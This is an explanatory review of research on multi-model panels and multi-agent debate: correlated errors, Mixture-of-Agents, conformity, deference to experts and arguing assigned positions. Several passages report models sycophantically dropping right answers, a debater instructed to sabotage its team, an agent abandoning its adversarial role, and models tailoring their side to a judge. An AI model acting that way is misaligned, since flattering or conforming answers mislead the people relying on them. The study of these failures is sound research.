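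Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't have the same blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. But when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation would remain even if the models had nothing in common.

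### How much a different company changes

Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap in errors, but usually not by much. In Kim and colleagues' two multiple-choice collections, models from the same developer had a rate of matching errors 2 to 7 percentage points higher, other things being equal. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on a mix of easier benchmarks, and almost no difference on a harder one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a wider gap among 17 models that answer questions about images, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. The small models in the estimation study showed no clear family effect.

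A correlation of this size greatly reduces the value of a large panel. If the errors of n voters all correlate at r, the voters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes by a standard formula. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 9 / 4.2, or about two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judge models from seven families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

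The loss can be larger if the panel includes weak models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A debate might do better if a model that was right could persuade the others.

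### What debate does with a shared error

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that it would. They assume that a model answers by first inferring a "concept" behind the question, roughly an interpretation or a way of solving it, and then writing a reply that fits that concept. After a round of debate, the weight of a concept θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ),

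where x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the debaters' last replies. The first two terms are what the model would use alone. Each reply then multiplies the weight by the probability that θ would produce such a reply.

For example, suppose that after reading the question a debater favours the right concept over a wrong one by 3 to 1. Suppose also that a reply based on either concept is twice as likely under that concept as under the other, so each reply doubles the odds in favour of the concept it is based on. After four replies based on the wrong concept and one based on the right one, the wrong concept leads by 8 to 3. The debater has treated the four wrong replies as separate pieces of evidence, even if they all came from the same gap in the training data.

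Estornell and Liu prove several results from this formula. As the number of identical copies grows, the probability that a further round changes the most likely concept falls to zero. As the number of similar replies grows, they outweigh the other replies and eventually the question itself. The most important result for mixing models is that the more debaters have the same misconception, the lower their expected accuracy at the end of the debate. A model has a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that come from the true concept, some wrong concept seems to explain the question better.

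This last theorem also supports mixing models, since replacing a debater that has the misconception with one that doesn't should raise accuracy. Estornell and Liu think adding other models is unlikely to help because their training data overlap so much, but that is a judgement about current models, not part of the proof. The other two theorems describe what happens as the number of replies goes to infinity, while most debates have between two and six debaters. The framework also doesn't represent the quality of an argument separately. It treats a refutation as just another reply that is more likely under some concepts than others.

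In Estornell and Liu's experiments, six debaters discussed each question for ten rounds. The teams were either six copies of one model or three copies each of two models, drawn from GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each of the three pairings was tested on four benchmarks, and in all twelve cases the mixed team scored below six copies of the better model. On arithmetic, for example, GPT-3.5 copies scored 88 per cent, Llama copies 33 and the mixed team 76. Estornell and Liu then changed the debate itself. Between rounds, the program kept the replies that differed most from each other and those closest to the question, and had a model correct misconceptions in them. This raised the GPT-3.5 copies' score on general knowledge from 74 to 79 per cent. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) also aims to improve debate, by giving debaters a memory of past debates and weighting replies by confidence.

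Later tests with newer small models mostly support the finding that mixing models is not enough by itself. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the better same-model team in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic problems, Qwen copies scored 58.8 per cent after debate, but a team of Qwen and Llama scored only 33.7. However, a team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0 per cent on the same problems, while copies of Llama scored 39.3 and copies of Ministral 20.7. Mixing can therefore produce large gains, but no one could have predicted this one from the two models' separate scores.

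A mixed team can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that a mixed team using Du and colleagues' method scored 72.9 per cent in one set of tests, the same as the best same-model team. The worst same-model team scored 63.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' gain from mixing models is harder to judge because the published results for it include no comparison with self-consistency, as *PACE* (2026) points out.

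### Mixture-of-Agents and its challenger

The best-known dispute over mixing models concerns a simpler procedure. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several "proposer" models answer a request and an "aggregator" model combine their answers into one. The full version adds layers between the two, in which each model reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. This resembles peer revision, though the models are told to synthesize the answers rather than reply to anyone's argument.

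Wang and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the score is how often it picks the new answer, adjusted for answer length. Six open models in three layers scored 65.1 per cent, compared with 57.5 for GPT-4o, then the top-scoring model. In a two-layer version, six different proposers scored 61.3 per cent and six answers from a single proposer scored 56.7, which seemed to show that the diversity of models was responsible for the improvement.

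Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the two-layer test but took all six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the six models. This setup, which they called Self-MoA, scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 59.1 per cent for the mixture with the same aggregator. In the original paper, WizardLM as the only proposer had already scored 63.8 per cent, more than the mixture of six. The 56.7 per cent that had made repetition look bad matches the score of Qwen1.5-110B, a weaker proposer.

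This is probably because a mixture usually includes models worse than the best one. On its own, WizardLM scored 53.1 per cent on these requests, while the weakest model scored 25.4 per cent. To separate quality from diversity, Li, Lin and colleagues tested about 70 combinations of proposers on each of three benchmarks, which covered knowledge, code and mathematics. An increase of one standard deviation in the proposers' average accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in diversity went with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Diversity helps, but not enough to justify accepting much weaker answers.

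Mixing should therefore work best among models of similar quality, and the results mostly fit this, though the gains are small. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B score almost the same on general knowledge. Six aggregated answers scored 69.0 per cent when all came from Qwen, 71.3 when all came from Llama and 70.7 when half came from each, so the mixture beat Qwen alone but not Llama alone. When answers were combined in sequence, adding Llama's answers to 30 from Qwen raised accuracy by about two points, while adding answers from a model five points weaker lowered it by more than one and a half.

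Chen found the same pattern with current models. Across all 455 possible trios from 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote scored on average ten points below the trio's best model on a hard benchmark. When the models were similarly accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors overlapped more, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

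Self-MoA also depends on knowing which model is best for the task. When Li, Lin and colleagues pooled the three benchmarks, so that no model was best at everything, two of the 13 mixtures narrowly beat repeated answers from the best model overall, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that the dispute depends on how the answers are combined. Both research teams had a model merge all the answers, so poor ones could make the result worse. If a judge could reliably pick the best answer instead, a wider range of answers would help. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* also finds that pairing different models could give considerably better results, provided that the judge always sides with whichever model is right.

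The case for mixing models is stronger for questions about values, which have no correct answer. In *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), debaters with different value perspectives discussed policy on child welfare and housing. Using a different model for each perspective, instead of one model for all, reduced the concentration of first choices on a single option by 25 percentage points for child welfare and 23 for housing. This benefit may not carry over to all writing. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, debate made creative texts less varied than voting did, even when the debaters came from different model families.

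### How to measure whether two models err differently

A user can test this with questions that resemble the real task and have known answers or, for checking texts, with documents that have known errors. Each model answers alone, and the user counts how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. In this invented example, model A is right on 160 of 200 questions, and the user is deciding whether to pair it with model B or model C, which are each right on 150.

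| | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 122 |
| Only A right | 20 | 38 |
| Only the partner right | 10 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Score if someone always picked the right answer | 85% | 94% |
| Error consistency | 0.57 | 0.06 |

The most important factor in choosing a partner model is how many questions it gets right that the first model gets wrong. B and C are equally accurate, but B could add at most 5 points to A's 80 per cent, while C could add up to 14.

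Goel and colleagues measure this overlap with error consistency, a metric they took from research on image recognition. It is (o − e) / (1 − e), where o is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that the models always succeed and fail together. For A and B, o is 170/200, or 0.85, and e is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.65, so their error consistency is 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57.

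This number counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so Goel and colleagues developed a version, called CAPA, that counts only matching answers as agreement and can use the probabilities each model assigns to the options. The distinction matters because a judge may notice a conflict between two different wrong answers but has no such warning when the wrong answers match. A user can check for this by reading the questions that both models got wrong and counting how often their answers match.

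Some wrong answers are common everywhere, so a test of whether models share errors needs a realistic baseline for chance agreement. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated the most confident errors of another type of automatic grader in 96.0 per cent of verdicts. A judge that is always too strict would repeat many of those errors anyway, so the paper compared this figure with how often each judge gave that same wrong verdict on similar items, which was 50.3 per cent. Comparisons of open-ended writing also need a realistic baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the apparent sameness of models' writing comes from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts.

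The user should also run A a second time on the same questions. If the second run corrects 8 of A's 40 errors, then B, which corrects 10, is only slightly more useful than a copy. In Chen's test with models of similar quality, errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.42 between different models, so a different model will often have an advantage over a copy. Small samples can mislead, though, because 10 questions out of 200 is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent.

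With three or more models, comparing them in pairs is not enough to predict how well a vote or a judge will do. For example, three models might each fail on two of four equally common types of question, with each pair failing together on exactly one type. In one case, all three are right on one type, and a different pair fails on each of the others. A perfect judge could then always find a right answer, but a majority vote would be right only a quarter of the time. In the other case, all three fail on one type, and a different single model fails on each of the others. A majority vote would then be right three-quarters of the time, and a perfect judge choosing among their answers could do no better. Every pairwise figure is the same in both cases, so the user has to count how often all the models fail and how often most of them do.

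## Do debating models change their minds, and for good reasons?

A debater that is right can help the others only if its arguments lead them to change their answers. A transcript is a poor guide to whether this happened, because how much a debater says it agrees may not match what it argues or whether it changes its answer. In the bus-lane example, debater B might write "I strongly agree with your point about the table", spend the rest of the message defending the 12 per cent figure, and finish by repeating that the sentence needs no change. Anyone counting expressions of agreement would wrongly conclude that A had persuaded B.

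Even a real change of answer may have little to do with the arguments. A debater may change its answer only because the program prompted it again, or because the other debaters outnumber it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to regardless of the facts, also leads debaters to conform.

### Opinions under friendly and hostile instructions

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured these things separately, using 50 questions from international opinion surveys that had no official right answer, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. The debaters were three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each line-up debated in pairs and as a group of three.

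Every debater first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph giving its reasons. It then replied to a message from another debater. With each reply, it also reported how much it agreed with that message, which option it now chose, and its current position. The other debaters saw only the reply. On some turns Qian added a friendly instruction to look for common ground, and on others a hostile instruction to stress-test every position. The remaining turns had no instruction about tone.

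Tone instructions had a large effect on reported agreement. Across the three line-ups and two group sizes, debaters reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5 to 19.3 per cent under hostile ones. Without a tone instruction the range was 64.7 to 92.4 per cent, so these models mostly agree by default. Only 9 of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement. In pairs under hostile instructions, copies of Terra mostly moved to qualified agreement and leaned towards disagreement in 12.0 per cent of replies, compared with 43.7 per cent for debaters from different developers.

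The debaters' own ratings mostly matched the text of their replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which saw neither those ratings nor the tone instructions, gave the same rating in 81.8 to 92.2 per cent of the replies it judged. Many mismatches were small. For example, Gemini rated about a quarter of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement. Qian checked 50 of Gemini's ratings by hand and agreed with 43.

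The debaters rarely changed their answers. In pairs, they switched options on 4.1 to 5.2 per cent of turns. Over whole debates, 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of final choices matched the initial ones, and groups of three changed no more than pairs did.

Most switches came when a debater openly conceded. When a debater strongly agreed with an objection from an opponent that had leaned towards disagreement, it switched its answer in all 35 turns where the two were copies of one model or came from the same family, and in 55 per cent of the 20 turns where they came from different developers. Debaters that kept disagreeing switched in at most 3.1 per cent of cases. A full concession therefore seems to be a fairly reliable sign of a changed answer, though full concessions are rare and these samples are small.

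Some switches were not really changes of opinion. In one debate, Terra first said that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that people reading the survey question would take it to be about real relationships, so "morally acceptable" was the clearer answer. Terra agreed and switched. It had good reason to, but its first answer had already rejected any moral condemnation, so the argument changed how it read the options more than what it thought of homosexuality.

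### A test with neutral filler

Qian found that Qwen and Inkling became more sure, on average, of the option they had already chosen. Both are open models, so researchers can read the probability they give each possible next piece of text and detect a loss of confidence even when a debater keeps its answer. From one of a debater's turns to its next, the average probability of its chosen option rose from 92.1 to 95.5 per cent for Qwen and from 96.3 to 96.9 per cent for Inkling.

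Having already stated an answer had a much larger effect. When Qwen's prompt contained only the question, the option it went on to choose had an average probability of 45.9 per cent. When the prompt also contained the start of the debate, including Qwen's own answer, the average rose to 93.0 per cent. Qian attributes the increase to the stated answer and excludes these first turns from the averages above.

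A second test isolated the effect of the argument. Qian gave a debater two prompts that differed only in the incoming message. One contained the opponent's actual reply, and the other repeated a neutral sentence about a moderator noting the time until it was about as long as the reply. In both cases, the debater then rated its own earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Since the messages were about the same length and the question was identical, a difference between the ratings should come from what the opponent had written.

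When both debaters leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's averages barely differed, at 6.97 and 6.84. After a message of strong agreement, the argument and the filler produced almost the same ratings. Objections therefore made Qwen less attached to its earlier reasons and wording, but its choice of option stayed nearly certain.

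To test whether the debaters kept their answers because nobody seriously opposed them, Qian went back to 300 points in the debates between models from different developers and privately told one debater to argue against the main conclusion of the message it had received. The other debater then leaned towards disagreement in 76.0 per cent of its replies, up from 25.7 per cent in the original debates, but it switched options in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent originally. The challenger often had to attack a view it had just endorsed, so an opponent with better reasons might have been more persuasive.

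Qian does not claim that the debaters should have changed their answers more often, or that debate makes answers better or worse. Keeping the same answer to a question of opinion isn't a mistake. The probabilities describe only what a model would write next after a particular prompt, so they don't reveal lasting beliefs. The study also used only English questions and a single wording for each tone.

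### When there is a right answer

Several researchers have found that debaters change their minds much more often on questions with right answers, and frequently when they shouldn't. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a majority vote on the debaters' first answers with a vote taken after the debaters had read each other's reasoning and revised their answers.

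On common-sense questions, all ten teams scored lower after debating. Seven scored lower on general knowledge, but only four on school mathematics. The largest loss was on general knowledge, where one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent. A weaker model could lower a team's score even when the stronger model had a majority. Two Llamas and a Mistral lost 8.2 points on general knowledge, while three Llamas lost 3.8. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than a point on every test. Each result comes from five runs of 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

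Wynn and colleagues also found that debaters changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite in their test of 23 models, so the balance depends on the models and the questions. Neither count shows how many of the changes would have happened if the program had asked the same model again without a debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna made that comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy saw the answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence of the other nine. In "self-correction", each copy received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy saw reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten copies, so self-correction also had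 the benefit of voting. The table gives the percentage of questions each team got right.

| Model and test | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, college subjects | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, college subjects | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
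| Llama 3.1 8B, college subjects | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. It also reportedly used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Conformity does not explain all of these losses. On arithmetic, a Ministral copy with the right answer abandoned it 70.0 per cent of the time after reading the others. Yet the copies agreed less after debate than after self-correction. In 56 of the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, most copies had been right at the start, so following the majority would have given the right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna think the longer prompt disrupted Ministral's reasoning.

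Qwen's results look more like conformity. After debating arithmetic problems, an average of 83.5 per cent of its copies gave the team's most common answer, compared with 73.0 per cent after self-correction. But debate caused few of the changes from right to wrong. Copies abandoned a right answer 6.9 per cent of the time in debate and 6.2 per cent of the time when they saw no other answers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that conformity sets in even when a debater can see only two others. Qwen's copies matched the majority answer 69.4 per cent of the time on arithmetic and 77.2 per cent on college subjects with two others visible, and 73.4 and 85.5 per cent with nine. But these rates seem to include copies that held the majority answer from the start and so did not conform. A better test is whether agreement was higher than after self-correction. With two others visible, it was higher on arithmetic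 (78.4 per cent, against 73.0 after self-correction) but barely so on college subjects (81.6 against 81.0). The evidence for conformity with so few visible debaters is therefore weaker than the matching rates suggest.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied the sycophancy between debaters directly in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, writing instructions for eight levels of it. The levels range from a "troublemaker", which thinks independently and readily disagrees, to a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even if that makes its answers less accurate. According to Bertalanič and Fortuna's summary, sycophancy made these debaters agree too early and left them less accurate than a single model.

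### Compromising with an expert

A debater has good reason to change its answer when another debater knows more. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters defer to the one who knows more. In one task, borrowed from research on human teams, four debaters ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one debater NASA's expert reasoning and measured how far the team's ranking was from NASA's.

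The teams' errors were 78.7 per cent larger than the expert's own when the teams did not know which debater was the expert, and 81.8 per cent larger when they did. Identifying the expert was therefore not the main problem. In one debate, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew had landed on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled their temperature. Another debater acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

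Teams that compromised more made larger errors relative to the expert on two of the three tasks of this kind, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69. The shortfall also grew as team size rose from two debaters to eight. But when Pappu and colleagues gave one debater the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, that debater did little damage. They suggest that compromise dilutes bad advice as well as good, though they did not test this explanation directly.

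The ranking tasks used two older, inexpensive models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also tested teams that included stronger models on 100 problems from each of five standard benchmarks. On one of these, a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, at least one team member was right on 47.5 per cent of the questions. Teams that did not know who the expert was scored 28.0 per cent, which is 41.1 per cent lower in relative terms. Teams that did know scored 36.0 per cent, well above the best single model's 29.0. The results therefore don't support the abstract's description of losses of up to 41.1 per cent even when teams knew who the expert was.

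Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and were half a point behind on the fifth. Discussion also improved the answers of teams that did not know, which scored two to fourteen points above a majority vote without discussion, but they still scored below the best single model on all five benchmarks.

### Why some debaters stand firm and others give way

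Qian's debaters seldom changed their answers, while many debaters in the tests whose questions had right answers changed theirs often. The studies differ in so many ways that any explanation of this difference is partly inference.

Whether debaters change their minds for good reasons probably depends on the type of question. On an opinion question, models trained on similar texts may have no new arguments to offer each other, and many of Qian's debaters seem to have agreed from the start. In mathematics, a debater can point to the step where another went wrong, which is a good reason to change an answer. This would fit Wynn and colleagues' finding that debate did the least harm on school mathematics. Common-sense questions may be the worst case, because they have a right answer but no calculation can prove it.

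The models differ too. Qian used recent models that reason at length before each reply. When Bertalanič and Fortuna ran the same debate with a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, its copies changed their answers in only 2.2 to 6.1 per cent of cases, close to Qian's rates. On college subjects it scored higher with debate (90.0 per cent) than with self-correction (87.0), but on arithmetic it scored slightly lower with debate (72.0 against 73.6). Size alone does not seem to help. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B with a 32-billion-parameter version, agreement after debate rose to 96.5 per cent, but the model still scored lower with debate (58.6 per cent) than with self-correction (63.0). This suggests that reasoning matters more than size, but the results come from one model of each kind and 100 questions per test.

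The instructions may also explain part of the difference. Wynn and colleagues told debaters to treat the other answers as advice and asked for "an updated answer". Qian told debaters not to change their position merely because the prompt asked them to report it. Du and colleagues had already found that changing the prompt's wording could slow agreement.

Finally, Bertalanič and Fortuna's debaters could usually see nine answers side by side, which makes a majority obvious. Qian's debaters saw the initial answers but then replied to one message at a time, and had at most two opponents. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of question while varying the instructions and the number of visible answers.

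### Attempts to reduce conformity

The simplest remedy is to hide the other debaters' answers, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's self-correction condition, but this also removes the debate. Self-correction did at least as well as debate in their main tests and used less compute. Its advantage did not hold when they made Qwen's answers more random by raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7. Debate then scored 61.7 per cent on college subjects and self-correction 60.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Showing each debater two answers instead of nine cut token use by more than half and left debate's accuracy about the same, though still below that of self-correction at the original temperature.

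Another option is to give confident debaters more influence, as the method in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* does. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test such a method, but they measured whether their models' stated confidence predicted which answers were right. Before debate, 78.5 to 95.6 per cent of the confidence scores were at the maximum of 100. Qwen's confidence averaged 99.1 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong. On college subjects, its confidence averaged 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points higher after debate. Weighting votes by these scores would therefore change very little.

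Identifying the best-informed debater worked better on Pappu and colleagues' benchmarks, raising the team's score by 7 to 12 points on four of the five and making no difference on the fifth. But the researchers identified that debater for each question using the answer key, which ordinary users don't have. They also tried letting debaters opt out, but even with the best-informed debater identified, this beat the ordinary discussion on only one of the five benchmarks.

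Telling debaters to be more critical could also backfire, because a debater that resists bad arguments may resist good ones too. In Qian's debates, hostile instructions and forced opposition changed what debaters wrote much more than what they chose. Qian recommends giving debaters different information or tools, so each can tell the others something new, but leaves a direct test to future work.

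Two of Pappu and colleagues' tasks show that this may not be enough. In one, a team of debaters ranked four candidates for student president, and each debater had private information about one candidate. The team's errors were 66.0 per cent larger than the expert benchmark when the debaters did not know who knew what, and 17.3 per cent larger when they did, although the uncertainty in the second figure is about as large as the figure itself. In the other, the Moon task, the researchers divided NASA's reasoning among the debaters. The errors were 113.4 per cent larger when the debaters did not know who knew what, and 110.1 per cent larger when they did.

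## Can a model argue well for a position it has been assigned?

Qian's debaters mostly agreed from the start, and hostile instructions changed their tone far more than their positions. Assigning one debater the opposing view guarantees a formal disagreement, but not a good case for that view. A weak case can mislead readers, who may see one side lose easily and conclude that nothing better can be said for it.

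### What a good counterposition has to do

Suppose the council's briefing argues that the bus lane should stay because it has made the average bus journey three minutes faster. A model that has to write the case against might produce this invented paragraph:

"Supporters of the lane think that nobody needs a car. But many residents depend on theirs, and a policy that ignores people's needs will fail. The council should do more research before it commits."

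This is a strawman, a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easy to defeat. The briefing contains no claim that nobody needs a car, and the last sentence would fit almost any proposal. The same objection, that the lane harms drivers, can be much stronger:

"Buses are three minutes faster, but that justifies the lane only if passengers gain more than other road users lose. In the morning peak, 600 bus passengers save a total of 1,800 minutes. The council's traffic counts show 900 people in cars whose journeys take four minutes longer, a total of 3,600 minutes, which is twice what the bus passengers save."

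The second version addresses the claim actually made, and even accepts that the buses are faster. It disputes an unstated premise the briefing depends on, that the gain outweighs the drawbacks, and provides its own evidence. A driver who opposes the lane would also probably accept it as a fair statement of the case, which is a useful test of whether a writer has understood a view or only imitated it.

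Passing that last test isn't enough, since people often accept bad arguments for what they already believe. A good counterposition also doesn't have to win. Supporters could reply that the delays will shrink as drivers switch to the bus, but they would have to address the numbers.

### The pull of the default view

On many contested questions, a model gives much the same answer each time nobody assigns it a side. This default view could interfere with an assigned role.

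The clearest evidence comes from political role-play with older models. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 played 40 invented Republicans and 40 invented Democrats, using life stories supplied in its prompts. These characters debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Another debater had only the instruction "You are an American", so its opinions showed the model's default. After each round of replies, every debater privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

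The default debater kept its position and the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first cycle. The partisans drifted the same way when the default debater was absent. When models playing Republicans debated only each other, they became more moderate, whereas like-minded people usually push each other towards the extremes.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default by training a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had produced while playing a partisan. The debaters' life stories stayed the same, but their opinions now drifted towards the new default, so the underlying model probably caused the drift. However, the ratings measure the debaters' stated opinions, not the quality of their arguments, and the prompts gave the debaters an identity without telling them to defend a side to the end.

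*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) tested whether a model can argue itself out of its default view. Two copies of a model argued for and against a statement in four speeches. A third copy rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the speeches. The statements came from the Political Compass, a 62-question test of political opinion, with added statements about misinformation and some nonsense claims, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. In a rigged version, the copy defending the third copy's original view was told to argue badly. The table gives the average change in the third copy's rating for five of the models.

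| Model | Reworded question, no debate | Fair debate | Rigged debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 (large) | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 3.1 (small) | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Fair debates often strengthened the reader's original opinion, but the figures don't show that models argue poorly against their own defaults. Mistral Large moved more than twice as far when the defence was poor, which suggests that the case against its default had some force and that a competent defence normally cancelled it. The small Llama moved almost nine points whether the defence was competent or poor. Qwen2 moved less after a debate than after a rewording of the question.

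These differences mostly reflect how firmly the reader holds its view. People can be just as firm. When 20 people read some of the debates, none changed their rating on abortion rights by even one point. The order of speeches may also have affected the results, because in Rennard and colleagues' published prompts, the speaker who agrees with the statement always speaks last.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how well models argue against their defaults. The researchers treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. They put 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They asked each question five times, then asked reworded versions, and kept only the 145 questions that each model answered consistently.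 In one format, both debaters wrote each round's speech at the same time, and every model argued both sides of every question. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

All four models were more successful when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, without being told which ones matched that model's view, it generally preferred those that went against that view. It rated them clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence and engaged more with the opponent, as a good counterposition should.

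Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may take more elaborate argument, as lying does for people, though they doubt that the comparison applies to models. Another possible explanation is that the judge, Haiku, favoured certain answers. On average, it chose the same answer to a given question in 84.5 per cent of its verdicts on these debates, whichever debater argued for it. If Haiku tended to prefer the same answers as the debaters, a debater arguing for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view too, and could win more often without arguing better. GPT-5-chat may have had its own biases, and no people judged the arguments. Still, this is the only one of the three experiments that compared the arguments themselves, and it found no sign that models write worse arguments for positions they would not choose.

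It also gives a reason to assign sides instead of letting debaters choose. Models often chose to defend the judge's view when the prompt described a judge likely to disagree with their own, but they rarely switched sides without such a description. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, so a fair test of an assigned position also has to vary who speaks second.

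### Generic objections

People often complain that models' counter-arguments raise objections that would fit any claim, but the evidence is mostly testimony. In *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) report that members of the Japan Parliamentary Debate Association told them such arguments often lacked strength. In early 2023, the team's debating program, built on GPT-3.5, lost to middle school students who had learned competitive debate in English.

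Ozaki and colleagues think the strength of a counter-argument depends on which premise it attacks. For example, someone might argue that schools should abolish homework because it cuts into free time. A model could reply that homework has benefits, which is true but doesn't rebut the argument. A stronger reply would challenge the unstated premise that pupils use free time more productively than homework time.

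The team had measured this skill in an earlier study. When GPT-4 judged a premise worth attacking, debate experts agreed 79 per cent of the time. For Claude 2.1 the figure was 51 per cent, lower than the 62 per cent for a baseline that always gave the more common label. These models are old, and a model can choose the right premise but attack it with a platitude. So the figures support part of the complaint, but they don't show how often models' objections are generic.

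A user can check for generic objections by applying them to a different proposal. If "the council should do more research" works equally well against longer library hours, it does not address the specific case for the bus lane.

### Giving in too early

A model assigned to oppose the others in a debate may agree with them instead. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes agents that debated and drafted constitutions, one of them in the adversarial role of "Hegemon". In some debates, the Hegemon agreed with the other agents and never acted as an adversary. The paper advises researchers who use adversarial roles to check that the agents keep to them.

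*The Social Laboratory* (2025) measured drift towards agreement in 362 debates between copies of a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The copies had no instructions to agree, but after three rounds the similarity in meaning between their final positions averaged 0.88, and after seven it was higher. This is an imperfect measure of agreement, because two texts about the same subject can be similar in most respects and still reach opposite conclusions. But the rise in longer debates suggests that the positions did move closer.

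Researchers guard against concession in different ways. A debate prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids debaters to concede or abandon the statement they are defending. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) added a critic model to make sure that arguments written for a judge kept to their stance throughout. These measures suggest that concession is a familiar problem, but they don't show how common it is.

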